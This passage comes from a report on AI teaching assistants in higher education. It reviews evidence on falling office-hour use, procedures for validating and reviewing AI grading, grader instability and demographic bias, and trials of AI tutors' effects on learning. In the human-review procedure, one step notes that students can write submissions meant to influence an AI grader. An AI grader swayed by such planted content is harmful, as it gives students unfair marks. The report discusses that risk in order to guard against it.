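| Autumn 2023 | 619 | 2.0 | no data |
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
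| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Office-hour visits per student fell by almost half in a year, while the course did not yet permit AI. They rose again in the semester when the course permitted AI. One likely reason is that students who wanted to look through their tests before a retake had to come to office hours. Some may then have found talking to a TA useful, but the rise doesn't show that students had gone back to bringing their homework problems.

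Other universities have seen declines of different sizes. At North Carolina State, Zahn, Hridi and colleagues, in *When GenAI Arrived, Forum Participation Fell*, found that forum contributions per student fell by 55% in one introductory course and 17% in another after spring 2023. The second course's two lowest semesters came after the university switched forum software, so AI may not be the only cause. At Duke, Ko and Stephens-Martinez (2026), in *Connecting Computing Students' External Help Resource Preferences and Internal Help Resource Usage*, studied 26 offerings of four computing courses and found that students' use of course help had fallen in some courses but not others.

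Outside computing, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One professor in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* noticed far fewer emails about logistics and fewer office-hour visits after introducing an AI assistant. In Times Higher Education's *Death of office hours 'damaging student-tutor relationships'* (2025), British academics describe waiting in empty offices. They blame larger classes, students' paid jobs and the pandemic as well as AI.

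AI has also changed how students help each other. Of the 17 students whom Hou and colleagues interviewed, 13 said that AI was now often involved when they asked classmates for help. One said that when students say they are struggling, someone will probably tell them to ask ChatGPT. TAs quoted in *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) say that students also often paste a TA's advice into ChatGPT instead of working through it themselves.

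Surveys suggest that many students still prefer to ask people when they are stuck. D2L's *Students Are Using ChatGPT Less for Academic Help* reports that the share of US students who turned to ChatGPT for academic support fell from 30% in 2024 to 17% in 2025, and that struggling students preferred classmates, instructors and TAs. Tyton Partners (2025) ran the survey, and D2L, which sells learning software, contributed to it. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* reports that 61% of British undergraduates used AI to have concepts explained, but a student can ask AI for a quick explanation and still go to a person when it doesn't help.

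### A lasting core or empty office hours

One view is that live teaching will remain the core of the TA's job. Computational Complexity argues that a great TA offers a human connection that no computer could. A student at Virginia Tech chose office hours over AI because it was "much more helpful to talk to someone face to face". If AI takes over routine questions and grading, TAs could have more time for such conversations.

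The opposing view is that students may stop using these forms of help even if AI never provides them well. Rob Briner, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told Times Higher Education that students don't see the value of office hours and are "voting with their feet". A student who gets an adequate answer from AI at midnight may not see a TA the next day, and so may never learn what the TA would have noticed.

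The second view is more convincing for office hours than for sections and labs. Office hours are voluntary, and a department under financial pressure could easily stop paying for hours that few students use. Sections and labs are on the timetable, and a lab with dangerous equipment needs a competent person in the room however good the software is.

Students may still need help even when attendance falls. In North Carolina State's second course, weaker students posted significantly less than stronger ones once AI was widely available, which had not been the case before. Students also may not turn to AI when human help is removed. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes study sessions in autumn 2023 in which ChatGPT-4 replaced human peer leaders for half an hour, and 34 of the 216 students assigned to it did not use it on any problem. A department that cuts office hours because few students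 come would need to find out whether the missing students are getting help elsewhere.

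## Checking the system's work before it reaches students

A department that keeps TAs in its labs and sections could still leave most of the written work to software. It would have to decide how much of that work a person checks before students see it. Checking everything catches the most errors but may take nearly as long as doing the work by hand. If nobody checks, students have to find the errors themselves, and many can't. Researchers have studied grading most closely, but a similar checking procedure would suit feedback and answers to questions.

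### A procedure for the department

1. Trial. The department runs the system on past work that people have already graded. A second person should independently grade part of it, to show how far the department's own graders differ. The department should also set some scripts aside while adjusting the prompt and test the final version on those.
2. Error limit. Before seeing the results, the department decides what would rule the system out. It might demand an average gap no larger than the one between two of its graders, a signed error close to zero, and serious errors (say, of a full letter grade) on at most 1% of scripts.
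3. Escalation. Some work always goes to a person, such as illegible pages, grades just below the pass mark, answers that use a method the rubric doesn't mention, and anything the model marks as doubtful.
4. Sampling. A person checks a random sample of everything else. Students can write submissions to influence an AI grader, so the sample should include work that the system graded with confidence.
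5. Appeals. Any student can ask for a person to grade the work again. Appeals can't replace sampling, because few students complain about a mark that is too high.
6. Repetition. The department repeats the trial whenever the model, the prompt or the rubric changes.

A 1% limit needs a larger trial than one might expect. If the system gets a share *r* of all scripts seriously wrong, the chance that a trial of *n* scripts contains no serious error is about

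(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a system makes serious errors on 5% of scripts, a trial of 20 scripts will show no serious errors 36% of the time. Sixty scripts without a serious error make a rate of 5% or more unlikely, but ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 scripts without one. A small course may never have that many scripts, which is a reason for it to keep more human review.

### Why another university's results are not enough

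At KAUST, the best models agreed with human graders at least as well as another person would, but that may not hold for other assignments or graders. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompt for each of three models, then compared the models' marks on the rest with the official ones.

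GPT-5.4's marks differed from the human marks by an average of 5.0 points out of 100 at Cambridge and 8.5 at Manchester Metropolitan. At Cambridge, its ranking of the assignments had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, within the range that earlier studies found between pairs of British markers (0.47 to 0.93). At Manchester Metropolitan the correlation was 0.34, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better there. Manchester Metropolitan's wider spread of marks explained only about an eighth of the difference in error between the two universities. Its assignments may have been harder for the models to judge, or its staff may have marked less consistently. The study can't separate these explanations because each assignment had only one official mark.

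The researchers also tried 27 prompts, and a different one worked best for each model. Including the full rubric made Gemini 3 Flash's marking worse and helped neither of the other models, although a detailed rubric had greatly improved the grading of Linux commands. A psychology rubric probably leaves more to the reader's judgement than a Linux one. Habibullah and colleagues likewise recommend against deploying a grader on the basis of one prompt's measured accuracy.

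The averages at the three universities also hid which students the errors affected. All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, their combined marks were 11.6 points above the human marks for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points below them for first-class work. These gaps exaggerate the problem somewhat, since a very low human mark is sometimes a mistake and the machine's higher mark may be right. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, allowed for this by using essays that two trained people had scored. The pull towards the middle remained on two of four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other. A department therefore needs to check errors separately for weak, average and strong work.

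A uniform bias is easier to correct. When Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks, its average error fell from 7.39 to 6.71. Stretching the marks to restore their spread raised the error to 7.58, because it enlarged the model's mistakes along with the real differences between students. A second AI would have been a weak check here too, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

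A department still needs to run a trial if it buys the newest model. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared late-2026 models with TAs on 56 student projects, using rubric items worth 100 points in total. GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points below the TAs' and Opus 5.5's averaged 41 points below, while the much cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash's averaged 10 points below. The models had a slightly different rubric and no report of what happened when the students' code ran, so the gap may be due more to the set-up than to the models. But a department could easily make the same mistake, and a trial would expose it before any student got a grade.

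A trial can also show how to improve the rubric. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade 520 handwritten submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad and a university quantum mechanics exam. One rubric gave one point for a "correct diagram" and two for a mathematical description. The model awarded 2 out of 3 to a student who had drawn the wrong kind of diagram. After the researchers listed the required axes, rotation and operations separately in the rubric, the model awarded 0.5, the same mark the examiner gave.

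The researchers then had the model grade everything again, page by page, and note where it found the evidence for each mark. Its marks differed from the examiners' by more than a point on 7% of question parts, down from 13%. The improvement might be smaller on a new exam, because they had revised their instructions after studying disagreements on these same scripts.

### Grading notebooks in a live course

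In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) describe a course that kept full human review. In spring 2026, their system graded two homework assignments and two lab tests in a machine learning course with 24 students at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. The students handed in notebooks, which combine code, results, plots and written analysis.

Answers in a notebook often depend on each other. Suppose a student has to remove one piece of information from a model that predicts house prices, retrain the model and explain how its accuracy changed. The right explanation depends on what the student removed. The system sends linked questions together so that the AI model grading them can follow the student's choice and avoid penalising one mistake more than once. The system also writes a rubric from the instructor's reference solution and loosens any item that would accept only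 the instructor's method. Staff check the rubric before grading starts, and they reviewed every score before releasing it.

To test stability, the researchers had four OpenAI models grade the same 23 notebooks from the first homework five times:

| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest gap between one student's totals | Cost of grading the class once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15 of 23 | 1 point | $2.41 |
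| GPT-4.1 mini | 11 of 23 | 3 points | $0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 23 | 5 points | $3.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 of 23 | 6.5 points | $0.61 |

GPT-4.1 gave the most repeatable marks, though repeatable marks can still be wrong. The researchers attribute its advantage over GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, mainly to randomness, which they could switch off for the GPT-4.1 models but not for the GPT-5 models.

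The system agreed well with two instructors on a small sample. The instructors independently graded five students' notebooks, giving 130 pairs of question scores. Their scores differed from each other by 0.24 points on average, while the system's differed from each instructor's by 0.15. But the instructors had built the system, so it may have suited their way of grading.

The researchers also re-graded 171 archived submissions from nine lab assessments held since spring 2024. GPT-4.1's totals differed from the staff's original totals by an average of 4.3 points out of 100 on the lab with the smallest gap and 26.3 out of 130 on the lab with the largest. Even on the latter, the two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.93, so the model ranked students much as the staff had but gave quite different marks. Grading practices had varied between terms, which may explain some of the difference. Because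 of this variation, a trial on a single term's work could have made the system look much better or worse than it was.

The instructors estimated that grading the first homework by hand would take about 10 hours, or 26 minutes per notebook. Checking the rubric took 15 to 30 minutes per assignment, but nobody timed the review of the scores, so it is unclear whether the system saved any work. It would have saved nearly 6 hours if the review took 10 minutes per notebook, and nothing if it took 25. No student asked for a regrade, but a person had checked every score, so this is little evidence of how well unreviewed grading would work.

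### Different marks for the same work

Larger tests have found similar instability. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam scripts four times. Two runs gave a script the same total in 67.5% of comparisons and totals within one point of each other, out of 40, in 77.2%. The paper calls this highly repeatable, and it is for most students, but the gap of more than one point in the other 23% of comparisons could affect whether a student near the pass mark passes.

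Corsi and colleagues repeated their marking of 165 assignments five times with the models' randomness turned down. Depending on the model, between 87% and 99% of the assignments stayed in the same degree class in every run. With the least stable model, more than one in eight students would have received a class that depended on which run was used.

Averaging several runs makes a mark more stable, but it doesn't remove a model's bias. Sunkavalli had 12 models repeatedly score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest model's marks averaged 219 points below the most generous one's, although the two ranked essays about equally well. Repeated runs are more useful for deciding which scripts a person should check, since a department can pick out those whose marks change between runs. Hajizada and colleagues cite a method by Korthals and colleagues that uses this idea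 and reduces graders' workload.

*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that earlier grading in the same conversation can bias later marks. Its remedy, starting a new session for every submission, is easy to apply.

Changing the model can shift everyone's marks at once. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average marks moved in all five. The largest shift was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, where the newer version marked 133 points lower on average. If an update like that arrived halfway through grading, the second half of the class would lose about 13% of the scale for reasons unrelated to their work. Staying with the old version isn't always possible. One provider withdrew a model during the study.

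A department can detect most such shifts with little effort by keeping a fixed set of scripts and having both versions grade them. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to reveal four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, took about 100. If people have already graded the scripts, the department can also use those grades to correct the new version's average.

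### What it costs to check 600 scripts

Suppose a course has 600 exam scripts and grading one by hand takes 15 minutes, or 150 hours in all. Software grades them instead and gets 30 seriously wrong. Reviewing a machine's grade takes 5 minutes, and re-grading a script from scratch takes the full 15. If people correct every error they see, the department has these options:

| What people check | Hours | Serious errors left |
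|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 |
| Every grade | 50 | 0 |
| A random 20% of the grades | 10 | about 24 |
| The 15% that the system flags as doubtful, re-graded from scratch | 22.5 | 12 |
| The flagged 15%, plus a random 20% of the rest | 31 | about 10 |

The flagged option assumes that the flags catch 60% of the serious errors, or 18 of the 30. Finding each error this way takes 75 minutes of work, compared with 100 minutes under full or random review, even though every flagged script takes three times as long to check. A random sample misses most errors, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many there are and for finding those the model made with high confidence. The estimate is rough, because a sample of 120 scripts would contain about 6 of the 30 errors on average but could easily contain 2 or 10.

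Flags may catch fewer than 60% of errors. In the final Olympiad stage that Pathak and colleagues studied, GPT-5.5 was confident about 1,724 of 1,898 question parts and did not flag them, but its scores on 87 of those differed from the official ones by more than a point. The published error rates imply that the 174 flagged parts contained about 60 such differences, so reviewing that 9% of the work would have caught roughly 40% of all the differences that large. That is far better than a random sample of the same size would do, but if flags caught only 40% of the errors in the example, re-grading the flagged scripts would leave 18 errors instead of 12.

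The department should choose the confidence threshold for flagging work from the confidence scores and errors in its own trial. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system that set its threshold this way to keep errors within a limit. A rule such as "review anything below 50%" might flag almost nothing. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking models to state their confidence worked better than inferring it from repeated answers, but the stated values clustered near the top of the scale.

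### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

People don't correct every error they see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers reviewed work that deserved an 8, while others reviewed work that deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly told some teachers that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader.

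When the score was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' own grades were still about 1.4 points away from the fair grade. When it supposedly came from an AI, the gap was 0.3 points larger, an increase of 22%. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference, and the gap averaged almost 2 points with either label.

Under both labels, teachers on average removed only about half of the original score's 3-point error, even with the correct answers marked for them. That remaining error was larger than the difference between the labels. The extra trust in harsh AI scores appeared mainly among younger, more highly educated and more technically confident teachers. Many TAs fit that description, though the differences between groups are uncertain. A real exam has no list of correct answers, so scoring errors would be harder to spot. But a TA who knows the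 course and must face the student afterwards may take more care than a survey participant.

TAs do correct some errors. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that TAs in the essay trial accepted 88% of the AI's judgements about rubric items and changed the other 12%. They didn't accept the judgements blindly, then, but these figures don't show whether they changed the right ones. At Kanpur, some TAs who reviewed AI comments passed errors on to students.

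Suppose, then, that reviewers in the 600-script example correct only two thirds of the serious errors they see. If *E* is the number of errors, *s* the share of them that people see and *c* the share of those that they correct, then

errors left = *E* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

Full review now leaves 30 × (1 − 1 × ⅔), or 10 errors, instead of none. Reviewing the random sample leaves about 26, and reviewing the flagged scripts leaves 18. Graders who re-grade without seeing the machine's mark should catch more errors, because they can't defer to it. If they corrected all the errors in the flagged scripts, and other reviewers caught two thirds of those in the random sample, the combined option would also leave about 10 errors but take 31 hours instead of the 50 needed for full review.

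A department can measure its reviewers' attention by slipping a few scripts with deliberately wrong marks into the queue and counting how many they correct. It has to tell the reviewers that it does this, and remove any planted marks they miss before releasing grades.

### Different treatment of different students

A reviewer who reads one script at a time can miss a bias that is visible only across hundreds. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) looked for such patterns in *Marked Pedagogies*. They had four models, including GPT-4o, comment on the same 600 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, and changed only the description of the student.

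When the prompt described the student as Black, the models gave more praise and wrote more about personal experience and leadership. Comments for students described as Hispanic or as English learners focused on grammar and correct English, while those for students described as white focused more on argument and evidence. Words typical of comments to English learners made up 4.9% of the relevant vocabulary when the prompt didn't describe the student and 8.7% when it said the student was an English learner. Each comment might seem helpful on its own, but over a degree some students would get less help with their arguments than others who had written the same thing.

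These results come from older models and school essays, and a university would have little reason to state a student's race in a prompt. When the prompts included only names associated with particular groups, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But many developers want to use a student's record to personalise feedback, which carries a similar risk. Describing a student as low-achieving made the comments shorter and more focused on spelling, while students described as strong got suggestions for developing their ideas. A department should give the model only the information the task requires.

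Tan told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that people should stay in control of how the software teaches, and recommended that teachers read comments before sending them. The outlet points out that AI feedback would then lose much of its speed. Reading the comments also wouldn't reliably reveal the pattern, since a teacher who sees a grammar correction can't tell whether another student would have got a comment on evidence instead. Submitting identical essays with different student descriptions is a better test.

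The largest recent test of AI on second-language writers' work covered marking. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a fine-tuned version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Trained examiners had already sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within the same band, the model gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish between 0.21 and 0.33 points more, on a 5-point scale, than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It moved 52% of the European-language speakers' low-band essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian-language speakers'.

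The make-up of the training essays did not explain the gap. However, each band covers a range of scores, and the European group's essays may have been nearer the top of their bands. Gayed concludes that bias and a real difference in quality may both play a part, and that the data aren't enough to separate them.

Changing an answer's wording while keeping its content gives clearer evidence of bias. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that informal or non-native phrasing lowered essay marks from two older open-weight models, Llama and Qwen 2.5, but hardly affected their marks for mathematics. Both models agreed only weakly with human marks, so better graders may show less of this bias. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) cites research at the testing organisation ETS in which ChatGPT marked Asian American students'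 essays 1.1 points lower than human graders did on a scale from 1 to 6, and other groups' essays 0.9 points lower. Raising every mark by the average shortfall would leave the 0.2-point difference between the groups.

A department can look for such gaps by calculating the signed error separately for each group in its trial, where the law allows it to use the data. Eight international students in a course are too few to measure a gap this small in one term, so the department would have to combine results from several years or courses. Human graders can have the same biases as the machine, and then comparing their grades would show no gap. The department can avoid that problem by having the machine re-grade the same answers with only the phrasing changed.

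### When review costs more than it saves

Reviewing the 600 machine grades saved 100 of the 150 hours, but that figure leaves out the other steps. Suppose a second person grades 100 old scripts for the trial, which takes 25 hours, and staff spend another 10 on the rubric and prompt. If 5% of students appeal and each appeal takes 15 minutes, that adds 7.5 hours. Full review then saves 57.5 hours in the first term. Re-grading flagged scripts and sampling the rest saves 76.5 hours.

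The trial takes 35 hours however many students sit the exam. Full review saves 10 minutes per script, or 9.25 after allowing for appeals, so a course needs about 230 scripts before it saves time overall. A class of 60 would lose time in the first term and would have to use the system for several more terms to recover it, provided no change to the exam or the prompt meant repeating much of the trial.

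Five minutes per review may also be too optimistic. Hajizada and colleagues cite an experiment by Nagakalyani and colleagues in which grading time fell by 24% when TAs could accept or override a model's ratings of programming assignments. If the same held for the exam scripts, each would still take more than 11 minutes, and the course would need about 740 scripts to make up the time spent on the trial within one term. The 600-script course would lose 6.5 hours.

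Review saves the most time when work takes a long time to grade but little time to check, such as a long program with an itemised rubric. It saves the least when the reviewer must redo the work to check it, as with an unusual proof, or when the work was already quick. A TA who has read a forum question about a deadline can answer it as quickly as they can approve a machine's answer. For such questions, the department should either let the software answer and check a sample of its answers, or not use it. Princeton's TAs also saved no time by checking AI drafts of comments.

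Some review is worth keeping even when it saves no time, because a student can lose a scholarship over a wrong final grade, and the law may require human oversight. A department should review every exam grade at first, and switch to reviewing only flagged grades and a sample of the rest after the system has stayed within the department's error limit for several terms. Practice exercises can start with sampling. Sampling is compatible with full automation because no person approves each grade, but in the 600-script example, checking and appeals still take about 38 hours per exam. In a course without TAs, the instructor would have to do that work.

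## Effects on what students learn

An AI TA's answer can pass every check and still leave a student knowing less than if she had received no answer. Suppose she is stuck on a probability problem, asks for help and gets a flawless solution. She follows every line, agrees with it and hands in her own version. Without the AI, she would have had to work out which method applied, perhaps after trying two that didn't, and she will have to do the same in the exam. By copying out a good solution, she misses two benefits of homework that *What's Old Is New* (Duchi, Hartog and Sun, 2026) points out. Homework gets students to test themselves and to spread their study over time, which are two of the most effective ways to learn.

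AI help can raise a student's homework mark even if she hasn't learned the material, so researchers who measured only homework would conclude that the AI had worked. To find out what students have learned, researchers have to test them without the AI.

### Practice marks and exam marks

AI can raise students' practice marks while lowering their scores on a later test. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. Some practised maths with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, with instructions designed to protect learning. Compared with students who had no AI, practice marks were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the next test, taken without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17%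 lower than those who had never had it.

If the students without AI had averaged 40 marks out of 100 both times, the results would look like this:

| | Practice, with AI available | Test, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 |
| GPT Base | 59 | 33 |
| GPT Tutor | 91 | close to 40 |

Bastani and colleagues' experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They conclude that students without safeguards tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm, but its users' very high practice marks did not lead to better test marks. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't help a student who copies its answers.

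Research on AI in schools shows a similar pattern. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of more than 800. In those 20, students did better while they had AI, but the effects were mixed when they worked without it.

### The University of Maryland trial

The largest university trial to find harm took place at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university had developed an AI assistant and that the provost asked for a study before offering it to all 40,000 students. The provost also co-wrote the paper on the trial, so the team had no obvious reason to want a bad result.

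*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) describes a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from the sciences to the humanities. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of the 30 to receive the AI tutor. It ran on GPT-4o and used retrieval-augmented generation to draw on materials that each instructor selected. Instructors could choose whether it answered directly or guided students towards the answer, and nobody had to use it.

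Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out scores are) lower where students had access to the assistant. If a course's grades average 80 out of 100 with an SD of 10, that is a loss of 3.7 marks, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, including those that the researchers could match only with a similar course, the loss was 0.29 SD (p below 0.10). Homework scores did not improve.

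Students also did less on the course website. In the same-course sections, page views fell by 0.37 SD and active days by 0.51 SD. Some of that is harmless, since a student who asks the assistant about a deadline doesn't need to open the syllabus. But recorded participation, which covers discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 SD, and students who use the assistant still need to submit their assignments.

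The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, the first in their families to go to university, as for others. About 73.8% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% involved practice or preparing for tests, and only 0.7% were for comments on the student's own work. Students who are thinking hard can also request explanations, so these categories don't show how many students were avoiding the work.

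### Whether the assistant caused the drop

Only about 15% of the students who had access ever used the assistant, and around 40% of those had a single session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes these figures from the paper and argues that they make its main claims unsupported at best. A simple calculation supports him. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, an average loss of 0.29 SD across everyone would require each user to lose

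0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

In the example course, that is a loss of 19 marks out of 100, often after one conversation. Even a very bad tutor would be unlikely to lower marks that much.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. An instructor might have answered fewer questions, expecting the AI to answer them, or students might have taken an official chatbot as permission to use ChatGPT for everything. Liu and colleagues say that readers have to consider the wider use of AI at the university and in society. If these explanations are right, the trial measured a change in how people taught and studied more than the effect of AI tutoring.

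Chance is another explanation, because the researchers randomised instructors and not students. Everyone in a section has the same lectures, deadlines and grading standard, so 80 students with one instructor provide much less information than 80 students with 80 instructors. If *N* is the number of students, *m* the average number per instructor and ρ the share of the variation in grades that lies between instructors, the trial is worth about as much as one with this many independent students:

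*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *N* is 2,379 and *m* is about 79. If a fifth of the variation lay between instructors, the formula would give an effective sample size of 143 students. Two random halves of a group that small could easily differ by a third of an SD with no AI involved. Comparing instructors within the same course removes some of this noise but leaves fewer instructors to compare. When only one of two sections has the assistant, the sections also have different instructors, so either the assistant or the instructor could explain a difference in grades.

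Final grades are a poor measure of learning here, partly because the instructors who award them know whether their class has the assistant. Many courses also give credit for quizzes and posts, so lower participation in those courses would reduce grades even if students knew just as much. Participation depends partly on how many online activities an instructor sets. The result by family background is even less reliable, because splitting a noisy estimate into subgroups makes it noisier.

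GPT-4o was already an old model by autumn 2025, but how instructors set up the assistant matters more than the model's age. The assistant answered directly by default, and only two instructors had its guiding mode on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't apply to AI that gives students more structured guidance.

The trial is good evidence that putting a chatbot on the course website does not by itself raise grades, if only because most students ignore it. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot lowered grades, and 0.37 SD is probably a poor estimate of any harm it did.

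### An AI lesson in physics

Harvard's best-known trial had the opposite result. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes how 194 students in an introductory physics course for life scientists took two lessons a week apart in autumn 2023. In the first week, one group went to class while the other worked through the same topic at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped the following week, so every student learned one topic each way. The classes used active learning, in which students solve problems together and the instructor responds to their attempts, so the trial compared the AI tutor with interactive teaching rather than a lecture.

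In a 2025 study led by Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, students averaged 4.4 on a test after lessons with an AI tutor and 3.6 after lessons in class. Their gains with the AI tutor were about twice as large, which implies a starting score of about 2.8. They also reported being more engaged in the AI lessons.

The tutor was carefully built. MindShift's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that Kestin gave it the correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. He told it to keep messages to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try first. The sessions were scheduled and supervised over Zoom, so students could not ignore the tutor the way Maryland's students did.

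Each student had only one AI lesson and took the test immediately afterwards, so the result doesn't show what students remembered in December or whether they would have kept using the tutor. An introduction to surface tension is also unlike most of a TA's work. Kestin found early signs that the tutor helped with basic homework problems but not with advanced ones. He thinks people are better at guiding a student they know, because they have "a lot of context", and he does not think the study supports replacing anyone.

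### AI that instructors designed themselves

The strongest evidence that AI can improve learning over a whole term comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and included 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had worked on the Turkish high school experiment.

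Each instructor proposed a use of AI for their own class before learning whether they would introduce it that term or wait at least one more term. They built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions instead of giving solutions, and simulated business clients for students to interview. The researchers then compared each class's exam results with those from the same instructor's earlier terms to see whether results had risen more in the classes with AI. Because a harsh grader is usually harsh from one year to the next, this comparison avoids much of the problem that made the Maryland study hard to interpret.

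Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers analysed individual students and by 0.26 SD when they analysed class averages. In the example course, 0.32 SD is 3.2 marks. The true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.06 SD or as large as 0.59 SD. Students' engagement and course ratings did not change detectably.

The instructors had volunteered, so they may have been unusually keen, and they had regular training and technical help. The researchers also decided during the study to drop ten sets of results because students could have used AI in the exams. Dropping them was sensible but unplanned, and choices made that late can affect a result. Because most classes combined several kinds of AI, the trial can't show which ones worked.

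The paper attributes the difference from the Maryland trial to instructors designing the AI themselves. That may be part of the reason, but Maryland's instructors could also choose materials and settings, and few changed the defaults. The trials also measured different things, one using supervised exams and the other final grades. The AI's design, encouragement and measurement all differed, so comparing the two results can't show which mattered most.

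Smaller university studies have mostly found gains or no difference:

- Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 students prepare for an exam with a cash or other incentive. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own.
- In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who studied a new topic with AI scored 0.25 SD higher, and the gain was still there a week later. Middle-performing students gained the most.
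- UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* compared two sections of an economics course. Encouraging 29 students to use AI raised their engagement and confidence but not their exam scores. A class that small could easily hide a gain as large as the one in the 19-university trial.

Fischer and colleagues' result suggests that more restrictions don't always mean more learning. Making students wait for help is different from refusing to do their homework, and it may waste their study time if the first page confuses them.

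### Allowing the AI TA in an exam

Trinity College Dublin let students use an AI TA during an exam. O'Regan and Kokaram (2026), in *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*, describe a master's course with 43 students in spring 2025. Their system ran on gpt-4o-mini and searched the course's slides, code and lecture transcripts. The students sat three supervised exams and could consult their notes in all of them:

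| Exam | AI TA | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet launched | 53.5% |
| 2 | Allowed during the exam | 52.5% |
| 3 | Launched, but not allowed during the exam | 52.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Students sent the AI TA 564 queries during the second exam, but O'Regan and Kokaram had deliberately chosen questions that it couldn't answer directly. If the questions were also harder, the AI could have helped a great deal without raising the average.

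The results are encouraging for instructors who want to set exams that are still worthwhile despite AI. But they provide little evidence about the AI TA's effect on learning, because the exams covered different points in the course and there was no comparison group without the AI TA. The average could have stayed steady whether the AI TA improved learning, harmed it or had no effect.

### When the teacher uses the AI

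AI can also affect students who never use it. A TA who works from AI drafts, the lowest of the four levels of automation, is in a similar position to a schoolteacher who uses AI to write a worksheet. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested for such an effect in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a randomised experiment in a chain of Turkish private schools. It followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle and high school students for ten weeks in spring 2025.

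In one experiment, some teachers received an AI assistant tailored to the national curriculum, while the rest taught as usual. Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important, and their motivation fell by 0.11 SD. Exam results did not change on average. But among students of teachers whose students already had lower marks before the experiment, achievement fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD, according to Kirschner in *Efficient ≠ Good*.

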